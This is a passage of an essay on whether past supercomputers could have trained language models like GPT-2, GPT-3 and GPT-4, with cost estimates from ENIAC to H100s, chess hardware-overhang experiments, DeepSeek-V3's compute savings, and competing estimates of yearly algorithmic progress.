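Changes in number format account for some of the progress, since these speeds are for 32-bit numbers on the two oldest chips, 16-bit on the A100 and 8-bit on the RTX 4090. But the first two rows end with the same chip and still give very different rates. A tenfold rise in price-performance takes about five years at 1.6x a year and thirteen at 1.2x. Epoch AI's fit to 470 GPUs, which gave 1.33x a year, covers both gaming and data-centre chips, so its result depends partly on how many of each there were in each period. A series of data-centre chips is safer for dating a large training run, because their price already includes much of the communication hardware that a builder would have to add to gaming cards.

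### What was feasible in 2012

The simulation shows that the chips and network links of 2012 were good enough to build a machine for a GPT-4-scale run, given several years' notice and enough electricity. It doesn't show that the run was feasible in 2012, even in the weakest sense, because no such machine existed. The run would have needed about 180 times as many GPUs as Titan, the fastest supercomputer of that year.

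Going by the budgets considered earlier, a giant company could have paid $1 billion for the cards, but it is doubtful that it could have paid $3 billion to $5 billion for the cluster and perhaps $8 billion for the building. At the usual depreciation rate, the amortised cost of the run would have been only $240 million to $400 million before energy. But that assumes the cluster would have had other work afterwards, and in 2012 nobody had such work for millions of linked gaming cards.

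Nobody was close to committing that much money either. According to The Register, the equipment behind Google's largest neural network of the period cost around $1 million. The simulation also relies on knowledge that came later. Its baseline design, the transformer, dates from 2017, and its rule of 20 training tokens per parameter dates from 2022. AlexNet's two cards could have performed at most 1.6e18 FLOP in six days, so a backer in 2012 would have had to pay for a run thirteen million times as large, without a scaling law for estimating what it would achieve.

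## Earlier supercomputers and the language models they could have trained

Nobody ever linked millions of gaming cards together, but governments did buy large supercomputers. The fastest computer of 2005 could have trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 predecessor to GPT-3, in about three or four months. It would have needed more than four thousand years for a training run the size of GPT-4's.

### GPT-2 on BlueGene/L

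IBM built BlueGene/L for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory in California. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, asked why nobody used it to train GPT-2. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute, so Dynomight collected four estimates, which run from 1.9e20 to 2.5e21 FLOP. The lowest assumes one pass through the training text, but GPT-2 made several. The highest matches a later model of the same size, whose developers used fourteen times as much text. Dynomight settled on 1e21 FLOP, equivalent to about five passes.

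According to TOP500's *November 2005* (2005), an edition of the twice-yearly list of the fastest supercomputers, BlueGene/L reached 280.6 trillion FLOP/s after IBM doubled its size that year. Dynomight's calculation is then a single division:

1e21 FLOP ÷ 2.8e14 FLOP/s ≈ 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days

The lowest and highest estimates of GPT-2's training compute would give 8 and 103 days.

This calculation uses the machine's speed on Linpack, a benchmark that involves solving a huge system of linear equations. Few useful programs run as fast. IBM's *The Evolution of the Blue Gene/L Supercomputer* (2005) rates each node, the machine's basic unit, at 5.6 billion FLOP/s. The 65,536 nodes are therefore rated at 3.67e14 FLOP/s in total, and finishing in 41 days would require a utilisation of 76%.

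Scientists measured the speed the machine sustained on real work. Gygi (2008) reports 207 trillion FLOP/s for Qbox, a program that simulates molecules, and Hazi (2007), in *Keeping an Eye on the Prize*, reports 101.7 trillion for a simulation of molten metal turning solid.

| Basis for the speed | FLOP/s | Share of rated speed | Time for 1e21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linpack | 2.8e14 | 76% | 41 days |
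| Qbox | 2.1e14 | 57% | 56 days |
| Assumed utilisation of 40% | 1.5e14 | 40% | 79 days |
| Molten metal simulation | 1.0e14 | 28% | 114 days |
| Assumed utilisation of 25% | 9.2e13 | 25% | 126 days |

A more pessimistic estimate, using 25–40% of the Linpack speed, is 103 to 165 days. Those speeds are 19–31% of the rated speed, and OpenAI got only about 20% from its V100s when it trained GPT-3.

The metal simulation ran at 75 trillion FLOP/s on its first full-machine run, and its programmers reached 107 trillion on short tests by tuning the routines that multiply small matrices. This is encouraging because training a neural network also consists mostly of matrix multiplication. But the 101.7 trillion figure comes from a seven-hour run, and GPT-2 would have needed the whole machine for months. *Large-Scale First-Principles Molecular Dynamics Simulations on the BlueGene/L Platform* describes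 earlier Qbox tests that reached 37% of the rated speed, so the later 57% evidently took further work by specialists.

Blue Gene/L had enough memory to train GPT-2. At 16 bytes per parameter, GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters need 24 GB during training. TechRadar's *Blue Gene /L retains top supercomputer title* puts the machine's total memory at 32 tebibytes, or 512 MB per node, so about 45 nodes could hold the 24 GB. If each copy of the model used 256 nodes to leave room for intermediate results, the machine could train 256 copies in parallel.

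The network was also fast relative to the slow processors. Each node could exchange 2.1 GB/s with its neighbours, so it performed only about 11 operations in the time it took to send a 32-bit number. A GTX 580 in the simulated cluster performs about 6,300 in the time it takes to send one. Data for a distant node had to share links with other traffic, but the metal simulation scaled almost perfectly from under 1,000 processors to more than 100,000.

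It is harder to say whether a team in 2005 could have collected the training text. OpenAI used about 40 GB from 8 million documents, and one of Dynomight's readers doubted that anyone could have gathered that much then. That much text was probably available, since 40 GB is roughly the text of 40,000 long books, and in 2007 researchers at Google reported building simpler language models from up to two trillion tokens of web text. Selecting good text would have taken more thought. OpenAI chose pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, but Reddit only opened in 2005, so a team at that time would have needed another filter, or a collection of newspapers and books.

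Tech Monitor puts BlueGene/L's price at about $100 million. Dynomight's figure of $290 million is the value of IBM's whole contract, which also covered a second supercomputer called Purple, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *DOE announces ASCI contract* (2002). At the depreciation rate used for GPT-4, a 100-day run on BlueGene/L would have used up about $9 million of the machine's value. Fifteen years later, GPT-3 cost an estimated $2 million to train and took about 300 times as much compute as that run would have.

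### The price of a larger model in 1946 and 2012

A research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology extended the comparison much further back. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, an essay of 2026, prices a model with 1e26 FLOP of training compute, about five times GPT-4's. It starts with ENIAC, the general-purpose electronic computer that the US Army acquired in 1946. ENIAC cost $487,000, drew 150 kilowatts and performed about 500 FLOP/s. If it ran without a break for its nine years of service, with electricity at two cents per kilowatt-hour, the cost per operation was

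($487,000 + $237,000) ÷ (500 FLOP/s × 2.84e8 seconds) ≈ $5.1e-6

Multiplying by 1e26 and adjusting for inflation gives about $9e21, or 70 million times the world's current annual output. Training would have taken 700 trillion ENIACs nine years. No budget or clever idea could have made such a model possible in 1946.

For 2012 the essay uses Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and arrives at $12 billion. The calculation has three steps:

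hardware and electricity for seven years = $97 million + $30 million = $127 million

computation in seven years = 2.7e16 FLOP/s × 0.25 × 2.21e8 seconds ≈ 1.5e24 FLOP

Titans needed = 1e26 ÷ 1.5e24 ≈ 67

Sixty-seven Titans at $127 million each would have cost $8.5 billion, or about $12 billion in 2026 dollars. This is the amortised cost of a seven-year training run. A run started in 2012 would have finished in 2019, long after better chips had made the project obsolete.

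To finish in 100 days, the developer would have needed

1e26 FLOP ÷ (2.7e16 FLOP/s × 0.25 × 8.64e6 seconds) ≈ 1,700 Titans

They would have cost $166 billion in 2012 dollars and drawn about 14 GW. The cost estimate may be too low, because the $97 million was, according to R&D World, the value of Cray's contract to upgrade an older supercomputer called Jaguar. AnandTech's *Inside the Titan Supercomputer* explains that Titan kept Jaguar's base and number of nodes and added new processors and GPUs.

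The essay's 2026 price of $105 million is for renting 70 million H100-hours at $1.50 an hour, assuming 40% utilisation. Buying the hardware would again cost much more. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s, which would cost $1.4 billion at $24,000 each, doubled to cover servers and networking. The price has therefore fallen greatly since 2012 whether one compares rental or purchase costs, as long as the measure is the same in both years.

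### Why Titan looks so much dearer than gaming cards

Erdil and Besiroglu priced the gaming cards at $5 billion for the same year and 1e26 FLOP. The 1,700 Titans would have cost 33 times as much. Most of the gap comes from how the two estimates count the hardware's speed.

Titan's rated speed is for 64-bit numbers, which physicists need for accurate simulations. Neural networks work well with 32-bit or shorter numbers. The GTX 580 performs 1.58e12 FLOP/s in 32-bit but only 0.198e12 in 64-bit, so the same run would take eight times as many cards at Titan's precision, which would raise their price to $40 billion.

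Different utilisation assumptions account for another factor of about two. The simulated cluster of gaming cards runs at 48% of its rated speed, while MIT FutureTech assumes 25% for Titan, a figure it checked with two language models. At 25%, the 64-bit cards would cost $77 billion. The remaining factor of 2.2 covers costs not included in the price of the cards, such as servers and a network, and the higher price of data-centre chips. Using the price of a complete Titan would widen the gap, because the $97 million paid only for the upgrade.

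MIT FutureTech's choice of precision understates Titan's speed. Titan's Nvidia K20X chips were about three times as fast in 32-bit as in 64-bit, so a developer using 32-bit would have needed about a third as many Titans. The 25% figure is harder to judge because nobody measured Titan's speed on a large language model. On Linpack, Titan reached 17.59e15 FLOP/s, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. That is 65% of its rated speed.

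The same speeds show what each machine could have trained on its own.

| Machine | GPT-2, 1e21 FLOP | GPT-3, 3.1e23 FLOP | GPT-4, 2.1e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueGene/L, late 2005, at 25–40% utilisation | 79–126 days | 68–108 years | 4,500–7,300 years |
| Titan, 2012, at 25% of its 64-bit speed | 2 days | 18 months | 99 years |
| Titan, at 25% of its 32-bit speed | under a day | 6 months | about 35 years |

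Titan also had enough memory for GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters need 2.8 TB of the machine's 710 TB. So the hardware for GPT-2 existed about thirteen years before the model, and the hardware for GPT-3 about seven years before. For GPT-4's compute, the interval from Summit in January 2019 to OpenAI's run was about three and a half years. The intervals shrank because AI developers' budgets caught up with those of government laboratories. However, all these intervals assume modern training methods, and why nobody had those methods earlier also has to be explained.

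### Whether ideas and data follow compute

MIT FutureTech argues that FLOP per dollar was the main limit on AI for seventy years, and that better algorithms and larger collections of text would have arrived sooner if computation had been cheaper. Its evidence is that many of the basic ideas are old. In 1948 Claude Shannon showed how to predict English text from the statistics of the preceding words and proposed the measure of predictive success from which today's developers derive their loss. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, a simple artificial neuron that learns, in 1957, and was discussing networks with several layers by 1962. Researchers discovered early forms of backpropagation, the method behind the backward pass, several times before it became common in the 1980s.

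Researchers applied these ideas to text about thirty years later. In 1988 IBM created Candide, a translation system that learned from the digitised records of the Canadian parliament. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman proposed predicting the next word with a recurrent neural network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. That same year, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote that slow serial computers kept most neural networks small. Their remark is good evidence because they were describing an obstacle they faced, without knowing what larger networks would later achieve.

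By MIT FutureTech's own figures, the price of the same model fell by a factor of 719 billion from ENIAC to Titan, but its essay gives the factor as 719 trillion. It therefore concludes that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times as much as investment between 1946 and 2012, when the correct figure is 1.7 times. The essay also gives growth rates for investment of 1.5x a year before 2012 and 4.3x since, but these look like growth rates for training compute, which rises with both spending and FLOP per dollar.

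If they are, the argument still holds in a simpler form. FLOP per dollar grew about 1.5x a year from 1946 to 2012, enough to account for all the growth in training compute without any increase in spending. Since then it has grown about 1.4x a year on MIT FutureTech's figures, which leaves about 3.1x a year to be explained by spending. Cottier and colleagues found almost the same rate when they excluded Google's TPU models.

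AlexNet is a useful test because its methods were old and it needed little compute. *Implementing old methods more vigorously*, a forum post, notes that AlexNet's designers didn't invent its convolutions, its simple activation function or backpropagation. The fastest computer of November 2000 ran at about 4e12 FLOP/s and could have supplied AlexNet's compute, at most 1.6e18 FLOP, in five days at full speed, or twelve at 40%. Hardware that could train AlexNet therefore existed more than a decade before 2012, but by then a graduate student could assemble it for about $1,500.

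This supports MIT FutureTech's view only if "hardware" means hardware that AI researchers could use. In 1998, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would be powerful enough for AI long before AI researchers had access to them, because their owners would reserve them for subjects like physics. AI would have to wait for cheaper machines, he wrote. Livermore did use BlueGene/L for such work, including simulations of how the metal tantalum solidifies under pressure.

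The transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and its successors, is mixed evidence for MIT FutureTech's argument. It processes all the tokens of a training passage at once, which helps greatly on parallel chips but little on a serial computer. Researchers in 1990 had no strong reason to look for it, which fits the argument. But BlueGene/L had 131,072 processors in 2005, and the transformer appeared only in 2017. Parallel hardware evidently didn't lead to the idea until language researchers had plenty of it.

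The transformer may also have been less necessary than it looks. Gwern argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that recurrent networks like Elman's would probably have worked at a large scale too, but with much more compute. If they needed ten times as much compute as GPT-2, BlueGene/L would have taken between two and three and a half years to train one. A missing algorithm can therefore delay a model even when the algorithm isn't required, because the available hardware is too slow without it.

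The claim about data is strongest for the distant past. A rich government in 1960 could have bought more computers, but it had no way to create the web, which required cheap personal computers and millions of people writing on them. MIT FutureTech adds that scanning library books at scale depends on software that recognises printed characters, which improves with more compute. By 2005 the web existed, so a lack of text explains much less of GPT-2's delay.

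### Not knowing that it would work

Dynomight begins with two obvious reasons why BlueGene/L didn't train GPT-2: nobody had invented large language models, and Livermore cared about nuclear weapons. Both are true, but neither explains why nobody had invented such models or was building supercomputers for them. Dynomight argues that cheaper computation let researchers try larger models, the results attracted more people and money, and those people had further ideas that gave better results. This cycle was slow when computation was expensive, because each step had to look worthwhile on its own.

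Dynomight contrasts this with the American decision in 1961 to land on the moon. Engineers already understood the physics of getting there and how to keep people alive on the way, and the government knew what success would look like. In 2000, nobody knew how to make language models much better, what that would cost, how long it would take, or how useful the result would be. A few million dollars of time on BlueGene/L was tiny compared with the moon programme, but it was a lot to risk on a model that might have produced nonsense.

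Dynomight separates the lack of knowledge from the lack of hardware by imagining a civilisation that collapses and takes a thousand years to recover the technology of 2005. Its people remember one fact about language models, that 1e21 FLOP is enough to train a useful one on a large amount of text. Dynomight thinks they would build one before their computers reached the level of 2018, but calls the question debatable. Gwern quotes a similar point about the atomic bomb from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the most important secret was that a bomb was possible, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already halfway to finding it.

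But the people in the story get more than encouragement, because they can use the number to decide how large a machine to reserve and the phrase "statistical models" to decide roughly what to run on it. They would still have to discover a design and a training method, and if a run failed, they wouldn't know whether the method was bad or the model too small. Each full-sized attempt would take 100 days, so they could make only three or four a year.

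Dynomight also concludes that a demonstration matters more than technical secrets, because rivals will invest as soon as they see what is possible. GPT-3 is a partial test of this claim. Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that many readers scoffed at the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and found the results disappointing. Five months later, by Gwern's count, nobody had published a model near GPT-3's size. Megatron-Turing NLG came seventeen months after GPT-3 and PaLM almost two years after it, both with more training compute. Five months is a short time to design, train and publish such a model, but the scoffing suggests that disbelief caused some of the delay. Gwern thinks conviction was a separate missing ingredient, as does Ilya Sutskever, who co-designed AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI.

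If chips had become cheap ten years earlier, MIT FutureTech would expect language models to have arrived nearly ten years earlier too, with the missing algorithms and text soon following the chips. Dynomight's cycle would also have started earlier, but the gain might have been smaller because people would still have needed time to run experiments, persuade colleagues and raise money. Both predictions depend on the cheap chips reaching many researchers, so one more supercomputer at a weapons laboratory would have changed little.

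The two accounts differ more about a world where the chips were the same but the knowledge came earlier. If somebody had published the transformer in 1995, MIT FutureTech's account implies that it would have lain mostly unused, as the perceptron did, until computation was cheap enough. Dynomight's implies that a convincing reason to expect success, such as a reliable forecast of what 1e21 FLOP would achieve, could have led somebody to pay to train a model like GPT-2 on the machines of 2005. The published design alone would have been much less persuasive.

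Knowing in advance that training would succeed could have saved far less time for a run of GPT-4's size. In 2005, even a government certain of success would have needed more than 16,000 machines like BlueGene/L, costing about $1.7 trillion, to finish the run in 100 days at 40% utilisation. A large company could not plausibly have bought a suitable cluster until some time between 2018 and 2020, so doubt about whether the run would succeed can explain at most about four years of the delay.

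## How better algorithms move the date: chess and GPT-4-level models

The dates so far are for a training run as large as GPT-4's. A GPT-4-level model can take less compute, and in December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one with about a sixth as much. Nobody can rerun the history of language models to see how far later methods would have moved the date, but chess allows a similar test, because a modern program can still play with only as much compute as an old machine could supply.

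### Stockfish on a desktop computer of 1994

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. It had 30 processors running at 120 MHz and 480 chips designed only for chess. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level while running a much later program.

The program was Stockfish 8, which searches through possible sequences of moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. Hippke limited the number of positions it could search in a game and had it play 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and against older programs. The results gave an Elo rating for each speed. Elo ratings predict the result of a game from the difference between the players:

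expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

A player rated 100 points higher than their opponent should score 64%. Hippke then used old benchmarks to work out which computers could have searched that many positions within tournament time limits.

On a 2019 computer, which performs about 100,000 million instructions per second (MIPS), Stockfish 8 had a rating of roughly 3,400. At 68 MIPS, some 1,500 times slower, its rating fell to 2,850, the same as Kasparov's. The Intel 486DX4-100, a desktop processor from 1994, reaches 70 MIPS, so with the right program it could have played at the champion's level three years before Deep Blue did.

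Hippke didn't run the games on a real 486. He estimated that his computing figures were off by perhaps 20%, and certainly less than 50%, and that his dates could be off by up to two years. Stockfish also had the same amount of memory at every speed, more than a typical 486 had. This probably overstates the old machine's strength only slightly, since Hippke later reported that memory size makes a difference of just a few Elo points.

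Hippke summed up the result as a hardware overhang of about ten years. This is a different measure from the three-year lead, which compares a desktop computer with a supercomputer. The ten-year figure compares Stockfish 8 with the best desktop programs of each period, all on ordinary machines, at the point where the gap is widest. Hippke puts that gap at two to three orders of magnitude in compute. If desktop computers double in speed every 18 months, a factor of 100 takes ten years and a factor of 1,000 takes fifteen, so ten years fits the low end of his range.

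Both numbers help date a capability. If the gap at Kasparov's level was close to its widest, desktop programs would have reached that level by themselves in about 2004. IBM reached it in 1997 by paying for special hardware, and better software could have reached it in 1994 on a machine that many households owned.

### Programs that suit bigger computers

Some progress in chess software may be of no use on an old computer. Programmers write for the machines they have, and a method that helps in a deep search may do little in the shallower search an old computer can run. Paul Christiano (2021) offered up to $10,000, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, for an experiment that would separate this adaptation from improvements that also help on old machines.

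Christiano proposed two matches. In one, an old program runs on the computer it was written for, and the experimenter slows a new program down until the two are equal. In the other, the new program runs on a new computer, and the old program gets more computing power until it catches up. In his made-up example, the new program needs only 1% of the old hardware to match the old program, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware to match the new one. The new program would then be 100 times as efficient at the old task, and the remaining factor of 100 in the 10,000 would come from adaptation to faster machines.

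Hippke's Stockfish 8 test had already covered part of the first match. He attempted the second in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), using Rebel 6.0, a 1990s program. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which shows that Rebel is weaker but not by how much. Their published ratings differ by 1,129 points, so one could expect about 2,200 games before the first draw.

A comparison of two versions of Stockfish worked better. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, good desktop processors became about eight times as fast at running the program. Software therefore contributed a yearly gain of 1.5x and hardware 1.3x. The eightfold increase in speed raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 Elo points. The whole gap between the versions is 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's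 own tests, in which versions play each other and the differences come out too large. Hardware therefore explains 30–50% of the progress and software the rest, at least in games of 30 seconds or less.

The factor of 32 still mixes improvement with adaptation, because Hippke measured it only at modern speeds. His earlier experiment suggests that adaptation matters. In it, Stockfish 8's lead over the programs of the day shrinks at the speed of a 386, the processor before the 486. Hippke's explanation is that a very slow machine can't do much with any algorithm.

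The proportions are broadly similar in other fields. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes an older survey by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem. She found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, which would make them a third to a half of the total. Grace advised treating the estimates as optimistic, because people tend to measure progress where it is fast.

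The chess result is also a limited guide to GPT-4 because Hippke's experiments measure the computing needed to run a finished program, while the date when a language model becomes affordable depends on the cost of making it. Stockfish 8 could have run on a 486, but its programmers chose their improvements by playing new versions against old ones on modern computers. Christiano wanted to exclude any such knowledge that the old team could not have afforded to produce. The problem is worse for programs based on neural networks. Leela Chess Zero reaches about 3,000 points on a Pentium 200, a mid-1990s processor, although it needs twice as much computing as Stockfish 8. But the network must first be trained, and one of Christiano's readers objected that nobody could plausibly have done that on hardware twenty years old.

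### DeepSeek-V3: a sixth of the compute

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP

GPT-4's training took 2.1e25 FLOP, 6.4 times as much as DeepSeek's. We can check DeepSeek's figure against the chip time it used. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the final run took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips. That works out at 3.3e14 FLOP/s per chip, about a third of the H800's rated speed with 16-bit numbers, which is a normal utilisation. If the leaked description of GPT-4 is right, DeepSeek used slightly more text than OpenAI and about an eighth as many active parameters.

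DeepSeek-V3 is at least as good as the original GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects and the test that developers most often quoted for both models. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4, and DeepSeek reported 87.1% for V3 before any fine-tuning. A gap that small means little by itself, and both scores are near the top of what the exam can measure.

DeepSeek's stated cost of $5.6 million covers only 2.788 million chip-hours at $2 each, so it excludes staff, data, experiments and failed runs. If development took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, as Cottier and colleagues estimate for other models, the computing alone cost $7 million to $22 million. If the final run's share was instead 10–23%, as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the computing cost $25 million to $58 million. Buying enough chips to finish in 95 days would have cost about $59 million at H100 prices, including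 servers and networking.

The fair comparison for V3's rental cost is the rent for GPT-4's final run, which was $63 million by the leaked account and $114 million at the same $2 an hour. GPT-4 took 57 million chip-hours, twenty times as many as V3. Less computation accounts for a factor of more than six in that difference, and faster chips for a factor of about three. In this case, better methods cut chip-hours by about twice as large a factor as better hardware did.

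Josephson credits the saving to V3's mixture of experts, a more compact form of attention, and arithmetic with shorter numbers. Shorter numbers make chips faster without reducing the number of operations, so their effect belongs with the factor of three. GPT-4 reportedly used mixture of experts too, but DeepSeek's version activates a much smaller share of its parameters, about 6% compared with 15% in GPT-4.

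A sixfold saving in the 28 months after GPT-4 finished training is a gain of 2.2x a year, or 2.9x if counted over the 21 months between the two releases. These rates are also specific to DeepSeek. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months before V3, took 30.84 million hours on H100s, eleven times as many as V3.

### How small can a GPT-4-level model be?

By late 2026 many models much smaller than DeepSeek-V3 were in use, but it's hard to say which GPT-4-level model took the least compute. Comparing models from different years needs a common scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that each score depends on the gap between a model's capability and a test's difficulty:

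score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the tests, a computer can find the capabilities and difficulties that fit all the scores best, even for two models that never took the same test.

The original GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this capability scale, and GPT-4o mini, a cheap model that OpenAI released in July 2024, scores 1.66. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4o mini's size or training text, so outsiders can't calculate its training compute.

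A better-documented candidate is gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that it did far better than GPT-3 on MMLU with about the same training compute, which would be a seventieth of GPT-4's. The paper doesn't compare it with GPT-4, but if gpt-oss-20b does match GPT-4, the compute needed for that level fell about fourfold a year between the summers of 2022 and 2025. gpt-oss-20b is also a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, so part of its ability comes from computation that the training figure leaves out.

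The measured saving also depends on the capability level. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tracked a much lower bar, a score of 15% on a harder version of MMLU after correction for guessing. Among major developers, the smallest training run that reached it shrank from about 1.3e23 to 2.5e21 FLOP in roughly two years, a factor of 50. With small developers included, the factor was close to 8,000. The saving at GPT-4's level is likely to be smaller, because a small specialised model can pass a low bar much more easily than a high one.

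### Why the yearly estimates disagree

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. Published figures range from less than 2x to 60x.

The best-known estimate for algorithmic progress is 3x a year, from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, who fitted a formula to language models published between 2012 and 2023. A group led by Parker Whitfill got the same central estimate in 2025 with a different statistical model. The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A low estimate comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), for which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author trained small models.

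| Estimate | Basis | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | New training runs of up to 1e19 FLOP, with methods and text from 2019 to 2025 | 1.57x | 1.49x–1.65x |
| Ho, Besiroglu and others | Published models, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x–64x |
| Whitfill and others | Published models | 3x | 2x–40x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability scale, main method | 6x | 2x–50x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability scale, two other methods | 10x and 20x | 2x–400x |
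| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16x–60x | 2x–200x around a best guess of 20x |

MIRI uses the most direct method. It picks a level on an index of test scores, finds each model that reached that level with less compute than any before it, and fits a line through those models. Across levels, the compute needed falls by a median of 16x a year, or about 60x by a weighted average. Lines fitted to so few points can be very unstable. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, it would multiply to 5^12, or about 240 million.

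Statistical models use more of the data but need stronger assumptions. The 2024 paper assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Mertens and colleagues found that this is badly wrong. After allowing for compute and release date, they found that Microsoft, the most efficient major developer, got as much from its compute as small developers would have got from sixty times as much. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Whitfill argued that such differences could severely bias the 2024 estimate, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times lower.

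Some of the high figures also include gains that the first developer to reach a level can't use. MIRI estimates catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of performance falls. A developer catching up can train a small model on a large one's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early case that kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. OpenAI couldn't use this method to reach GPT-4's level in 2022 because it had no stronger model to learn from.

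Better text is another large part of what people call algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argued that it is the main part, though he saw signs that algorithms proper had begun to contribute more. Patel and Han's experiment supports him at small scale. At 1e19 FLOP, six years of better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The product of these factors is 44, but the joint gain was 1.57x a year, or only 15x over six years. Combining separately measured improvements can therefore overstate the total substantially.

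The agreement on 3x is weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of 3–4x a year and argues that they measure different things, including the cost of running a model. When Epoch AI includes the training that follows the main run, its best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x.

The choice of rate strongly affects the date for a GPT-4-level model. For a fixed budget,

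yearly gain = hardware gain × algorithmic gain

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses annual gains of 1.4x from hardware and 2.8x from algorithms, or 3.9x combined. With the 1.35x for hardware used earlier and 3x for algorithms, the cost of training a GPT-4-level model falls from $40 million to $1 million by early 2025. If algorithms improve 10x a year instead, the cost reaches $1 million in late 2023, and if they improve 1.57x a year, it reaches $1 million in 2027.

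The same rates also apply backward in time. If methods improved 3x a year, matching GPT-4 with methods from three years earlier would have taken 27 times as much compute. On the supercomputer Summit, training would have taken 18 years instead of eight months.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A single yearly rate implies that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM, an older recurrent network, to the transformer, saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate effects would have given 21.7. After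 adding estimates from other papers for better text and further changes, the total at small scale was still below 100. Ho, Besiroglu and others had estimated the whole gain from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the gap widens with compute. At one level of error the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, and at a lower one 29 times. Extending the two curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gives:

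| Change | Saving at 1.3e22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352x |
| Better balance between parameters and text | 3.7x |
| Everything else | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,400x |

The change from LSTM to transformer and the better balance make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, much of the measured progress came from running a few inventions on ever larger computers, and hardware matters more than the yearly rates suggest.

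The evidence for the size of the effect is thin. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 1e17 FLOP, so the curves extend at least five orders of magnitude beyond the data. A small error in their slopes would greatly change the figure of 352. LSTMs have also had much less tuning at large scale than transformers. The direction is better supported, because the gap already widens within the range Gundlach and colleagues tested.

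Josephson and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion by separating inventions that help at any size from those that help only in large models. Three of the first kind together reduced the compute needed to train a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 by a factor of 3.5. They estimated from the literature that the transformer gives a reduction of 10 to 50 times at large scale. Another example of the second kind is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs. It seemed to offer little when its inventor tested it in 2019, because memory wasn't a problem in small models, but it became valuable as models grew.

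Such an invention is also hard to discover without a large computer. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve itself, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson answered that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, more than almost anyone had a few years ago. He thereby concedes part of the objection, since such experiments are still tiny compared with GPT-4's run.

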